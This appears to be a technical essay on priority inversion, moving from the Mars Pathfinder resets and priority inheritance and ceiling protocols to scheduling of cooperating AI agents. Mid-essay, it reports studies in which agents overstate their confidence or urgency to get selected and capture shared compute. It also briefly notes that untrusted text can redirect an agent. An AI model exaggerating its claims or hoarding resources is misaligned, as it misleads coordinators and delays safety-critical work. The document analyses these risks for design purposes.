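# Priority inversion and resource contention among cooperating AI agents

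## Priority inversion and the Mars Pathfinder resets

Priority inversion is a fault in which an urgent job waits while a less urgent one goes first, reversing the order the designer intended. It occurs in systems where several jobs share something that only one can use at a time. Engineers have studied it since about 1980 in operating systems and real-time computing, which deals with programs whose results lose their value or do damage when they arrive late. The standard example is Mars Pathfinder, the NASA lander whose computer repeatedly reset itself on the Martian surface in July 1997.

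The same conditions now arise among AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools to read files or run commands and using the results to decide what to do next. Companies run many agents side by side that share files, databases, tools, spending limits and the servers that run the model. Usually a delay wastes only money and patience. It is more serious when the waiting agent is safety-critical, meaning that its delay can cause or prolong harm. Such an agent may check other agents' actions before they take effect, roll back a bad change, or stop an agent that has gone wrong. If a rollback agent waits ten minutes because an agent tidying the documentation has locked the files, that is a priority inversion in the engineering sense.

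### Three tasks and one lock

A real-time system divides its work into tasks, which are pieces of a program that the operating system can start, pause and resume. The designer gives each task a priority based on its urgency, and a scheduler runs the highest-priority task that is ready. When a more urgent task becomes ready, the scheduler preempts the running task, pausing it so that the more urgent one can run. The paused task later resumes where it stopped.

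Tasks also share data, and two tasks that change the same data at the same moment can corrupt it. Programmers prevent this with a lock (also called a mutex, for mutual exclusion, or a semaphore), which lets only one task at a time use a resource. A task takes the lock, works on the shared data and releases the lock. The work in between is its critical section. A higher-priority task can take the processor from a lower-priority one at any moment, but any task that needs a lock held by another has to wait for its release, whatever its priority, because breaking in would leave the data half changed.

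Suppose one processor runs three tasks called Low, Medium and High. Low and High share a lock that Medium never uses. Low needs the lock for 3 milliseconds of processor time, and Medium has 50 milliseconds of unrelated work to do.

| Time (ms) | Event | Task that runs next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low starts | Low |
| 1 | Low takes the lock and enters its critical section | Low |
| 2 | High becomes ready and preempts Low | High |
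| 3 | High requests the lock and has to wait; Low still needs 2 ms | Low |
| 4 | Medium becomes ready and preempts Low, which still needs 1 ms | Medium |
| 54 | Medium finishes | Low |
| 55 | Low releases the lock and High takes it | High |

High waits from millisecond 3 to millisecond 55, so its blocking time, the time a task spends waiting for lower-priority tasks, is 52 milliseconds. Low spent two of those milliseconds working on the shared data, and no scheduler could have avoided that wait without risking the data. The other 50 went to Medium, which has lower priority than High and does not use the lock. The scheduler and the lock both followed their rules at every step. If Medium had needed five seconds to finish its work, High would have waited five seconds, and if more medium-priority tasks had kept arriving, High might never have run.

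Rostedt (2006), in *RT-mutex implementation design*, a guide to how the Linux kernel handles such locks, separates these two parts of the wait. A high-priority task that waits for a lower one to finish its critical section suffers an ordinary priority inversion, which is usually unavoidable. This inversion is bounded because a designer who knows the length of the longest critical section knows how long the wait can last. The inversion becomes unbounded when unrelated work can prolong the wait without limit, as Medium does in the table. The Linux design aims to prevent only the unbounded kind. It uses priority inheritance, which gives the holder of a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. With priority inheritance, Low would run at High's priority from millisecond 3, Medium would have to wait at millisecond 4, and High would get the lock at millisecond 5.

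*Experience with Processes and Monitors in Mesa* (Lampson and Redell, 1980), from the Xerox laboratories in Palo Alto, gave an early description of the three-task case. Xerox was using the Mesa language to write an operating system for a personal computer. Mesa bundled shared data and the lock that protects it into a unit called a monitor. The paper's sequence differs from the table only in that the middle process preempts the low one before the high one appears. The remedy was to give each monitor the priority of the most urgent process that ever enters it, which real-time engineers now call a priority ceiling, and to raise any process to that priority while it is inside. Lampson and Redell did not think every system needed this remedy. It adds overhead, and if only processes with adjacent priorities share a monitor, no other process can have a priority between theirs.

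Several other faults can keep a task or an agent from making progress, and they need different fixes. In a deadlock, agents wait for one another in a circle. For example, one holds the file and wants the database, while another holds the database and wants the file. A priority inversion ends once the holder of the lock gets to run, but a deadlock lasts until someone breaks the circle. *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents compete for shared resources, focuses on deadlock. Lampson and Redell gave the simplest fix, which is to have everyone take locks in a fixed order. In a livelock, the agents stay busy but keep obstructing one another, for instance when two of them collide, back off for the same length of time and collide again. In starvation, an agent never gets the resource because others keep going ahead of it.

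### What happened on Mars

Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. Ten days later its computer reset itself for the second time in just over three days, interrupting the transmission of a panorama. The Associated Press reported in *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break* that a spokeswoman for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that ran the mission, said the machine had too much data to handle, like a home computer with too many jobs at once. As a precaution, controllers planned to schedule activities one after another. Overload was part of the cause, but an overloaded computer should fall behind on its least urgent work, and this one had missed a deadline for one of its most urgent tasks.

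Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, gave the detailed account of the fault in an email that December. According to *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997), a single processor controlled the whole spacecraft under VxWorks, a commercial operating system from Wind River. The instruments exchanged data with the processor over a shared connection, the 1553 bus, in a cycle that repeated every 0.125 seconds. Two tasks served the bus. One, bc_sched, set up the transfers for the next cycle, and the other, bc_dist, distributed newly arrived data to the tasks that needed it. In every cycle, each of the two checked that the other had finished.

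The priorities were sensible. Only one task, part of the operating system, ranked above bc_sched. The task that controlled entry and landing came after bc_sched, followed by bc_dist and then most other spacecraft functions. The science tasks, including ASI/MET, which gathered weather data, ranked lowest.

Most tasks picked up their bus data from a double-buffered area of memory, where the writer fills one copy while readers use the other. ASI/MET was the exception. It received its data through a pipe, a message channel that VxWorks provides, and it waited for messages with a VxWorks function called select(). Inside select() there is a lock, which protects the list of channels that a task is waiting on. The failure then ran as follows:

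1. ASI/MET called select() and took the internal lock. It was just about to release the lock when medium-priority tasks preempted it.
2. Those tasks ran until bc_dist woke up for its part of the cycle.
3. bc_dist tried to write the newest weather data into the pipe. That needed the same lock, so bc_dist had to wait.
4. More medium-priority tasks ran, and ASI/MET got no processor time in which to finish releasing the lock.
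5. bc_sched woke up to prepare the next cycle, detected that bc_dist had not finished, and declared an error. The computer reset.

A watchdog restarts a system when some part of it fails to finish on time. On Pathfinder, bc_sched's check served as the watchdog. The reset restarted all hardware and software. Data already in memory survived, but the controllers' remaining commands for that day were cancelled, and those activities had to wait until the next day. The restart didn't fix the cause, so the same combination of weather readings and heavy medium-priority work could trigger the fault again.

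The team found the cause with a recording tool that one of its engineers, David Cummings, had built to find a different bug. The tool logged system events continuously, and bc_sched already contained code to stop the recording and dump it when this error occurred. The dump was too large to send from Mars, so the engineers ran the spacecraft's activities repeatedly on their laboratory equipment until the fault appeared there, which took less than 18 hours. Reeves wrote that the priority inversion was obvious from the recording.

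The repair changed one setting. VxWorks could create a lock with or without priority inheritance, and Wind River had left inheritance off for the lock inside select() because it made the function slower. An undocumented global variable controlled this option. Changing it would turn on inheritance for every select() lock created afterwards, since the team had no easy way to change only the lock involved in the resets. This could have affected other behavior, but Wind River's engineers concluded that the loss of speed would be minimal and that select() would work as before, provided that only one task waited on any given channel, which was true on Pathfinder. JPL tested the change extensively on the ground and then sent it to Mars, where it corrected the problem.

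Tests before launch had not revealed the fault because it occurred only when weather data was coming in while medium-priority tasks were under heavy load. The team had tested up to the highest data rates it expected, but the rates from the surface were higher. The reset had occurred before landing, but nobody could reproduce it, and the team gave priority to the software for entry and landing. Reeves defended that choice because the team knew the spacecraft would recover from a reset. His article *Priority Inversion*, published two years later in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, gave the same account.

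Many programmers know a version that differs from Reeves's in its details. It comes from Mike Jones of Microsoft, who heard a talk by David Wilner, Wind River's chief technical officer, and circulated a summary a week before Reeves wrote his own account. *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997) correctly describes the mechanism, with a low-priority weather task, a high-priority bus task, and medium-priority work in between, and correctly identifies priority inheritance as the fix.

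| Point | Jones | Reeves |
|---|---|---|
| The lock | On a shared memory area, the "information bus" | Inside the VxWorks function select() |
| Work that kept the weather task from running | One long-running communications task | Several medium-priority tasks |
| Trigger of the reset | A watchdog timer | bc_sched's own check in every cycle |
| Damage | Loss of data at each reset | No loss of collected data; activities slipped to the next day |
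| Reason inheritance was off | Engineers thought the bus task too time-critical to spend time on it | Wind River's default setting, which JPL overlooked |
| Route of the repair | A short program for a C interpreter that was still on board | The mission's specialised patching procedure |

Reeves took part of the blame for the discrepancies. Wilner had consulted him before the talk, and Reeves, unable to find his notes, had answered incorrectly from memory. On the points in the table, his written account deserves more trust because he led the team, whereas Jones was reporting a talk about someone else's project. Other retellings also contain errors. McHale (1997), in *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch*, described the repair as a lasting change to the tasks' priorities, but inheritance raises a task's priority only while a more urgent task is waiting. The introduction to *A Conversation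 with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) dates the resets to 27 September, nearly four weeks after McHale had reported the repair.

For a designer, the most useful detail is why priority inheritance was off. Jones says the engineers weighed speed against protection and chose badly, but according to Reeves they never made that choice. They had protected the locks on critical data elsewhere in the flight software but "just missed" this one, which was inside a bought-in function.

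In the summary, Jones also credited the discovery of priority inversion to Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and John Lehoczky, whose 1990 paper on priority inheritance is the classic treatment. Schneider (1998), in *Re: What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, objected that Lampson and Redell had published both the problem and a remedy a decade earlier, but added that they had not analyzed the remedy quantitatively.

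### When the tasks are agents

There is some disagreement about how much of this applies to language models. *HiveMind* (2026), which describes a scheduler for coding agents, is based on the claim that contention among agents has the same structure as the contention that operating systems have managed for decades. *Position* (2026), which argues for bringing concurrency control to systems of many agents, recommends adapting the old protocols rather than using them unchanged. The structure does carry over, since an inversion needs only a lock, a holder, an urgent waiter and unrelated work, but much of the classical advice depends on quantities that do not.

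With agents, the length of critical sections changes most. Real-time programmers keep them short, which is why High's 2-millisecond wait in the table was tolerable. An agent that reads a shared file and writes it back calls the model in between, perhaps many times. In *CoAgent*, which presents a system for coordinating agents that change the same files or servers, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that agents hold locks for minutes, while databases hold them for milliseconds. Some agents run for hours or days, and under a strict locking scheme they would keep their locks until they finished. Agents also read widely before they act, searching whole code repositories, so a scheme that locks everything an agent has read soon locks a great deal. Unlike compiled code, an agent may also forget to release a lock.

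Even a bounded priority inversion is harmful when critical sections last minutes. Lampson and Redell faced a smaller version of this problem when they considered letting fast and slow hardware share a lock. They noted that the fast side's worst-case response time can never be shorter than the slow side's critical section, called this a fundamental deficiency, and kept the two apart. A safety check that needs one second has the same difficulty if it shares a lock with an agent that may hold it for four minutes. Priority inheritance would keep other work from lengthening the wait, but the check could still be delayed by the full four minutes.

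Those four minutes are also hard to predict. A real-time engineer can measure or calculate the longest time a piece of code will take, but agents' running times vary widely. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of traffic, 11.7 million model requests, on a commercial platform with more than 10,000 graphics processors. Tasks started by users had a median duration of 21.1 seconds, but one in a hundred lasted more than 24.5 minutes, about seventy times as long. Tasks that started automatically were shorter, with a median of 7.6 seconds, and had a similarly long tail. These figures are for whole tasks, and nobody on the platform was measuring critical sections, but if an agent holds a lock while it works, the time it holds the lock is just as uncertain.

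Even when the task is known, an agent's token use and running time can be hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models attempt the same 500 programming problems four times each and counted the tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On average, the highest token count for a problem was about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases it was thirty times the lowest. When the models were asked beforehand how many tokens they would use, their guesses were systematically too low, and the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may guess better. Some of the uncertainty comes from outside the model. *ThunderAgent* (2026), which presents a system for serving agents, found that running times were fairly steady for tools on the same machine but volatile for remote services,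 which are affected by network delays, other users' load and rate limits (caps on calls or tokens per unit of time).

Unpredictable durations cause delays even without locks. *Presage* (2026) tested several existing schedulers on a mix of short, medium and long agents sharing a small model. The schedulers could not predict which agents would finish soon, so long agents delayed many short ones. Even with the best of these schedulers, the average agent took nearly twice as long to finish as under an ideal scheduler given every duration in advance.

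On Pathfinder, one processor ran one task at a time, and a medium-priority task kept the lock holder from running by taking the processor. Agents run in parallel on many machines, so a medium-priority agent cannot stop a lock holder in that way. It can still take model capacity that the holder needs for its next step. *AgentLens* (2026) measured where agents spend their running time and found that waiting for the model's interface was the largest phase in every agent framework it examined. This shows that agents depend heavily on the model, but not how much of the wait is queueing and how much is the model processing requests.

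The three-task case can also arise among agents that share a model server. Suppose a documentation agent has locked a configuration file and needs four more model calls of ten seconds each before it can release the lock. A rollback agent needs the file. If the server is otherwise idle, the rollback agent waits 40 seconds. If thirty coding agents that never touch the file are also sending requests to the server, each of the documentation agent's calls first spends a minute in the queue. The rollback agent then waits 280 seconds, and longer if more coding agents arrive. Raising the documentation agent's priority at the lock would not shorten the wait, because the delay occurs at the model server, which has no information about the lock.

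The coding agents can belong to different projects. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, only 0.225 percent of pairs of requests that branched off from the same point in one workflow ran at the same time. Competing requests there therefore come mostly from separate pieces of work, and a diagram of a single workflow would not show the competition.

Priorities have less force among agents. VxWorks enforced Pathfinder's priorities at every switch between tasks, but in many agent systems the only sign of urgency is a sentence in the prompt, which the model may not follow. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems function by function, lists priority inversion among the open problems because long tasks can delay safety checks unnoticed. It also lists a security problem: text from an untrusted source can enter the prompt and change what the agent does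 next.

Pathfinder also had a safe fallback. A reset lost part of a day's work but no data, and the team had designed the spacecraft to survive several in a row. Agents seldom have anything comparable. *HiveMind* estimates that a coding session may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, and an agent that fails halfway has already modified files but typically cannot resume where it left off. Lyu and colleagues also pointed out that a command to a live server takes effect immediately, and restarting the agent does not undo it.

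## Listing what agents share and who can block whom

To prevent priority inversion, the designer first lists every resource that more than one agent uses, which agents use it, and for how long. They then give each agent a priority and draw a graph of which agents can wait for which others. The designer can do most of this before the system goes live, using configuration files and the logs of a trial run.

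### The inventory

Locks are the easiest shared resources to find. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems built from agents, gives a broader list: tools, model services, memory, knowledge bases, verifiers and human support. Rate limits and budgets belong on the list too, because an agent that has run out of calls or money stops even when every lock is free.

| Resource | What makes an agent wait | What to write down |
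|---|---|---|
| File, database and deployment locks | Another agent holds the lock | Every agent that takes the lock, how long it keeps it, and any second lock it takes meanwhile |
| Tool servers | Other agents' calls fill the queue | How many calls can run at once, and the largest burst |
| Model capacity | Other agents' requests go first | The order of the queue, and everyone who sends requests to it |
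| Rate limits | The provider refuses calls until the next time window | Which agents share the account or access key |
| Budgets | Other agents have spent the money or tokens | Who draws on the budget, and what happens at zero |
| Safety gates (checks that an action must pass before it takes effect) | The gate is busy with other agents' actions | Which actions need the check, and how long one takes |
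| Human approvers | Requests pile up | Working hours, approvals per hour, age of the oldest request |

Asking the agents what they share will not produce this list. *ToolSched* (2026), which presents a scheduler for agents on a single computer, explains that each agent usually runs in a container, an isolated environment that keeps programs from interfering with one another. By default, an agent in one container has no information about the others, although they all compete for the same machine. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and models, publishes design guidance for agents. Its *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* points out that all agents in a customer's account draw on the same model capacity, so two teams can slow each other down even if neither knows about the other's agents.

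A more reliable method is to list the machines, accounts, access keys, directories and outside services each agent touches, then regroup the list by resource. Any resource that two or more agents touch goes into the inventory. Purchased components need to be checked in the same way, since the lock that stopped Pathfinder was inside one. Large systems need one entry per role, with the number of agents in that role. Lyu and colleagues mention a commercial product that coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job.

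The times should come from measurement. *Presage* recommends that schedulers treat an agent's running time as a distribution instead of a single figure. For a lock, that means recording the typical hold time, the longest hold in the logs, and the limit after which the system takes the lock back. If there is no limit, that should be recorded too, because later holds may be longer than any in the logs.

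It also helps to count the model calls an agent makes while holding a lock, since each may have to queue at the model server. A coding session consists of dozens of calls, according to *HiveMind*, and the agent must send them one at a time because each depends on the previous response.

The software around an agent has to record how long the agent holds locks and how long it waits for them. *ToolSched* explains that a model is almost entirely insensitive to timing, because the result of a tool call just becomes more text in its input. Unless the software adds a timestamp, an agent that waited nine minutes for a file reads the same text as one that waited a second.

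Average load is misleading for tool servers. *PeakBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents call tools, describes agents that identify several independent calls and send them all at once, regardless of what the hardware can handle. A server that is idle for most of the hour may still have a long queue when an urgent call arrives.

### Ranking agents by the harm of a delay

An agent's priority should reflect the harm its delay can cause. To judge this, the designer needs to know what continues while the agent waits, how quickly the damage grows, whether anyone can undo it, and when it becomes too late for the agent to help. The general importance of the agent's work matters much less. For example, an agent that prepares a company's annual accounts does important work, but on most days it can wait until the evening.

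*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, uses three factors to set how closely an agent should be monitored: the stakes of its actions, their reversibility, and its affordances, meaning its tools, memory and planning abilities. Altering critical code or handling financial data counts as high stakes, while scheduling and summarizing count as low. Payments, deletions and sent messages are irreversible.

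These factors rate the harm an agent can do by acting, which may have little to do with the harm caused by making it wait. An agent that deletes old logs needs close monitoring because nobody can restore what it deletes, but it can safely wait until tomorrow. To set priorities, the designer can apply the same factors to whatever continues while the agent waits. For example, if a faulty release is charging customers twice, the stakes are financial and the payments are hard to reverse, so the agent that can roll back the release deserves a high priority, even if the rollback itself is routine.

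AWS calls "treating every agent as equally important" a mistake and recommends separate tiers, but it gives high priority to user-facing agents and ranks background agents below them. A rollback agent would count as background work under that scheme because no user sees it.

The same kind of work can also be more urgent at some times than at others. Scheduled replacement of passwords and access keys can wait an hour, but replacing a key that has just leaked cannot. Assigning priority to an agent's current task is therefore better than assigning it to the agent.

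### Who may set a priority

Someone responsible for the whole system should set the priorities and keep them outside the agents' prompts. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* proposes a similar separation. A dedicated arbiter agent settles conflicts when another agent requests it, using rules in a separate configuration store, and refers any it cannot resolve to a human. The guidance resolves resource contention by priority but gives no method for setting those priorities.

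Automatic rules can raise an agent's priority when an event outside its control occurs, such as an alert from a monitoring system. An agent may know of an emergency that no rule covers, so it should be able to request a higher priority but not grant itself one.

Experiments on related questions support this restriction. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose stated confidence determined whether a coordinator selected their contributions. They kept each agent's answer and evidence fixed and changed only what it stood to gain. When agents benefited from being selected, their stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a score that rewarded accurate reports reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed the cutoff.

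If selection is worth *b* to an agent, and *η* is the weight of the accuracy score, then overstating its confidence by *d* brings a penalty of *ηd²*. An overstatement that gets the agent selected therefore benefits it whenever *b* > *ηd²*. With *b* = 0.1 and *η* = 1, that covers any overstatement up to about 0.32. An agent near the cutoff needs only a tiny exaggeration, for which the penalty is almost zero. The same reasoning applies to a queue in which a slightly higher claim of urgency moves an agent ahead of its neighbour.

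Zhou and colleagues also tested two payment rules that cancelled the benefit of selection. In a version of the test where software showed agents the expected payoff of each possible report, the share of agents crossing the cutoff fell from 75.3 percent to 2.1 percent under one rule and 0.8 percent under the other. Both rules depend on checking afterwards whether a sample of the answers was right. Claims of urgency are harder to check, because once an agent has been served promptly, nobody can observe the harm a delay would have done.

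A few false claims can make routing by claimed quality worse than routing at random. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) simulated ten agents of known quality, three of which greatly overstated it. A router that relied on the claims sent every task to those three, and the average quality of the work was 0.55, compared with 0.68 when choosing at random and 0.95 when choosing by true quality. The simulation involved no language models, so it is not evidence of how often agents exaggerate.

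*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying priorities. Its agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to move up the queue. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap capacity, leaving the others with slower or unaffordable service. Across the paper's experiments on competition, warnings in the instructions often failed to prevent such behaviour while the environment's rules still allowed it.

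In all of these studies, an agent stood to gain from going first. Agents that work for one company usually have no explicit reward for going first, so they may exaggerate less. But each still has a task to finish, and a prompt that calls the task urgent, or a hostile document the agent reads while working, could also lead it to exaggerate.

Priorities can also spread when one agent hands work to another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents tend to treat a request from another agent as authorised. They recommend narrowing the authority at each handover and checking it again at each privileged action. Applied to priorities, this means a helper agent gets at most the priority of the agent that started it, and only for that job.

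### Drawing the graph

The designer combines the inventory and the priorities into a wait-for graph. Arrows run from each agent to every resource it may have to wait for, and from each resource to every agent that may hold it or use it up. Arrows also run from each agent to any other agent whose output it needs. A priority inversion is possible wherever a path leads from a higher-priority agent to a lower-priority one, and a deadlock is possible wherever a path returns to its starting point.

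The arrows should come from logs and configuration. *PeakBench* notes that agents asked to plan their own tool calls sometimes invent dependencies and miss real ones.

The arrows between agents often show that work which looks unimportant is urgent. Suppose a low-priority agent keeps an index of which releases passed their tests, and a rollback agent uses the index to choose a safe version. If the index is out of date, the rollback cannot start until the indexing agent has caught up. The indexing work is then as urgent as the rollback, and its deadline is earlier because the rollback has to run after it.

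An agent's effective priority is the highest among its own priority and the effective priorities of all agents waiting for its output. This rule applies along the whole chain, so if the indexing agent is urgent and needs a report from a testing agent, the testing agent becomes urgent too. Priority inheritance applies the same rule to lock holders while the system runs. The designer usually has to arrange this for outputs, because a scheduler that tracks only locks and queues has no record that one agent needs another's report.

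Permanently raising the priority of every low-priority agent that can block a high-priority one would leave few agents at low priority. Removing the dependency between them is often better. For example, if a release can't go out until the indexing agent has updated its entry, the rollback agent will never have to wait for the indexing agent.

### An example with a guard agent

The following system is invented, but its parts are common. A guard agent watches a company's online service. When it receives an alert about a bad release, it must roll back to the previous version within 10 minutes. The rollback takes 2 minutes and requires three locks: the deployment lock to replace the release, the credential lock to keep the access keys from changing partway through, and the log lock to record what the agent did. The agent requests the locks one at a time and holds each until the rollback is complete.

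| Agent | Priority | Lock it may hold | Time | Effect of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | High | All three | 2 minutes of work | The bad release keeps running |
| Build agents | Medium | None | 30 minutes of model calls queued | Developers wait for their builds |
| Documentation | Low | Deployment | 4 minutes | New help pages appear later |
| Credential rotation | Low | Credential | 3 minutes | A routine change of keys slips |
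| Archiving | Low | Log | 4 minutes | Old logs stay on expensive storage |

All the agents use one model server, which handles requests in order of priority. The guard agent's requests go first, so the build agents barely affect it directly. The low-priority agents' requests go last, but the times given for these agents assume that their requests never wait in a queue.

```
guard (high)
 ├─> deployment lock ─> documentation (low) ───────┐
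 ├─> credential lock ─> credential rotation (low) ─┼─> model server ─> build agents (medium)
 └─> log lock ────────> archiving (low) ───────────┘
```

Each lock puts two blocking paths in the graph, one that stops at the holder and one that continues to the build agents.

| Lock | Bounded path | Unbounded path |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Guard waits while documentation finishes its work | Documentation, still holding the lock, waits behind the build agents' model calls |
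| Credential | Guard waits while credential rotation finishes its work | Credential rotation, still holding the lock, waits behind the build agents' model calls |
| Log | Guard waits while archiving finishes its work | Archiving, still holding the lock, waits behind the build agents' model calls |

The paths in the right-hand column repeat the Pathfinder fault, with the model server in place of the processor. The server's priority order protects the guard agent's own requests, but it also lets the build agents go ahead of the agents that the guard agent is waiting for. The guard agent's maximum total wait depends on the rules for granting the locks.

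The graph has no closed loop, but a small change would create one. Suppose the credential agent also restarts the service after changing a key, and takes the deployment lock while it still holds the credential lock. The guard agent could then hold the deployment lock and wait for the credential lock, while the credential agent holds the credential lock and waits for the deployment lock. A fixed order for taking locks would prevent this by requiring the credential agent to take the deployment lock first, as the guard agent does.

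### What official and industry guidance covers

Existing guidance covers parts of this inventory. In a 2026 report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent an identity, capping helper agents and their use of resources, and graphing how information flows between agents. They also recommend that organisations set a maximum workload for each human reviewer and track measures such as the age of the approval queue. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

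The report also describes agents using up a shared resource. A team of agents has a daily pool of credits for an outside service, each agent uses as much as helps its own task, and the pool runs out long before the reset. Every agent then stalls, including those that used little. Reid and colleagues discuss this failure under agents from different organisations with competing interests, where they also warn that an agent may misreport its priority or need. They allow that a single team can count as an organisation. But a company whose agents all share a goal could still easily conclude that the problem does not concern it, although none of the agents in the guard example has a conflicting interest.

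*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) identifies six failure modes for agents within one organisation. Contention is not one of them, and the report does not mention locks, deadlock or priority inversion. The nearest failure mode is "mixed motive dynamics", in which agents that each pursue a sensible goal produce a poor result together. A graph of information flow would also miss contention between the guard agent and the documentation agent, because they never exchange messages and the graph would have no line between them.

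AWS pays more attention to contention, but mostly after it has occurred. Its arbiter guidance recommends tracking which pairs of agents and which types of resource conflict most often, and redesigning those first. AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* describes five levels of maturity, and measurements of contention lead to targeted redesign only at the highest. Ranking conflicts by frequency suits everyday slowdowns, but those involving a guard agent that acts twice a year will never be near the top, however much damage one late rollback would do.

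When the system is overloaded, AWS suggests denying low-priority agents access to their tools, much as Reid and colleagues suggest pausing them. This can cause the blocking that the inventory is meant to find. If the documentation agent holds the deployment lock when this happens, it can't finish and release the lock, so the guard agent has to wait until the overload passes. Before using such a rule, an operator should check the inventory for agents that hold locks and let those finish.

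## Calculating the longest wait: priority inheritance and priority ceilings

The guard agent has 10 minutes to roll back a bad release and may find low-priority agents holding all three locks it needs. Whether it finishes in time depends on how the system grants locks and raises priorities. *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) defines two sets of rules and proves how long a task can wait under each. The proofs assume a single processor and tasks that never pause voluntarily once started. Both assumptions fail for agents, but the calculation is easiest to follow with them.

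### Priority inheritance

The full rules of priority inheritance are:

1. The processor runs the ready task with the highest current priority.
2. A task must take the lock before it enters a critical section. If another task holds the lock, it waits.
3. A task that holds a lock runs at its own priority until a more urgent task has to wait for it. It then inherits that task's priority, or the highest one if several are waiting.
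4. Inheritance passes along chains. If Low holds up Medium and Medium holds up High, Low runs at High's priority.
5. On leaving the critical section, the task returns to the priority it had on entering, and the most urgent waiting task can proceed.

Other engineers later found a mistake in Rule 5. The rules also delay some tasks that never use the lock. While Low runs at High's priority, Medium has to wait for it. Sha and colleagues called this push-through blocking and accepted it because otherwise Medium could delay High.

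A lower-priority task can delay High only if it is already inside a critical section when High starts; otherwise High preempts it. When the task leaves that critical section, it loses its raised priority, High takes the processor, and the task can't enter another critical section until High has finished. Each lower-priority task can therefore delay High only once, however many locks they share. Each lock can also delay High only once, because only one task holds it at a time. If *n* lower-priority tasks and *m* locks can delay High, then High waits for at most min(*n*, *m*) critical sections. With three such tasks and four locks, the limit is three critical sections.

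These delays can all occur in the same run. Suppose Low takes lock A, and Medium preempts Low and takes lock B. High then starts and needs A, then B. It has to wait for Low to release A and then for Medium to release B.

Inheritance does not prevent deadlock either. If Medium holds B, and High preempts it, takes A and then requests B, Medium resumes at High's priority. If Medium then requests A, both tasks wait forever, whatever their priorities.

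### Priority ceilings

The priority ceiling protocol solves both problems by sometimes refusing a lock that is free. A lock's priority ceiling is the highest priority of any task that may use it. The original protocol keeps inheritance and adds a test:

1. The designer gives every lock its ceiling before the system starts.
2. When a task requests a lock, the system finds the highest ceiling among all locks that other tasks hold.
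3. If the task's priority is higher than that ceiling, it gets the lock.
4. Otherwise it waits, and the task holding the lock with that ceiling inherits its priority.
5. When the holder releases that lock, its priority drops back and the most urgent waiting task can proceed.

In the example with locks A and B, both ceilings equal High's priority because High uses both locks. When Medium requests B, Low already holds A. Medium's priority is not above A's ceiling, so Medium must wait even though B is free. When High starts, only A is held, so High waits for one critical section instead of two.

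High can never wait for more than one lower-priority task. Suppose two could delay it. Both would have to hold locks when High starts, and one of them must have taken its lock while the other already held one. The earlier task can delay High only if one of its locks has a ceiling at least equal to High's priority. The later task could take its lock only if its priority was above that ceiling, and therefore above High's. This is impossible because the later task has a lower priority than High.

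A similar argument rules out deadlock. In any circle of waiting tasks, one task took its lock last, when another task already held the lock that the last task would later request. Because the last task may use that other lock, the lock's ceiling is at least as high as the task's priority. The last task would therefore have failed the test and could not have taken its lock.

A simpler version, the immediate ceiling variant, drops the test. A task rises to the lock's ceiling priority as soon as it takes the lock and returns to its earlier priority when it releases the lock. On one processor, no other task that might use the lock can run in the meantime, so the longest wait is the same as under the original protocol. Lampson and Redell's remedy for Mesa worked this way. Locke reported in *Priority Inheritance* (2002) that no commercial operating system offered the original protocol, because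 of the overhead of implementing it, but that several standards, such as POSIX and Ada 95, included the immediate variant.

| Rule | When the holder's priority rises | Test for a free lock | Longest wait on one processor | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority inheritance | When a more urgent task waits | None | min(*n*, *m*) critical sections | Possible |
| Original ceiling protocol | When a more urgent task waits | Priority above the ceilings of all locks that others hold | One critical section | Impossible |
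| Immediate ceiling variant | When it takes the lock | None | One critical section | Impossible |

### The response-time equation

A task also loses time to more urgent tasks. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, combined all the delays in one equation:

```
R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / Tj⌉ · Cj
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
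| R | Response time: the longest time from the task's release to its completion |
| C | The longest time the task needs for its own work |
| B | Blocking time: the longest wait for lower-priority tasks |
| j | Any task with a higher priority; the sum Σ covers all of them |
| Tj | The shortest time between two starts of task j |
| Cj | The longest time task j needs for each run |
| ⌈ ⌉ | Round up to the next whole number |

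The rounded fraction is the number of times task *j* can start before the task under study finishes. The task under study is safe if *R* is no greater than its deadline, *D*.

*B* depends on the locking rule. To calculate it, the designer considers each lock used by both a task with lower priority than the one under study and a task with equal or higher priority, and finds the longest time a lower-priority task holds that lock. Under priority inheritance, *B* is the sum of these times. *Real-time systems*, a set of lecture slides by Vardanega (2010), gives this formula. The sum overestimates the wait when there are fewer lower-priority tasks than locks. Under the ceiling protocols, *B* is only the largest of these times.

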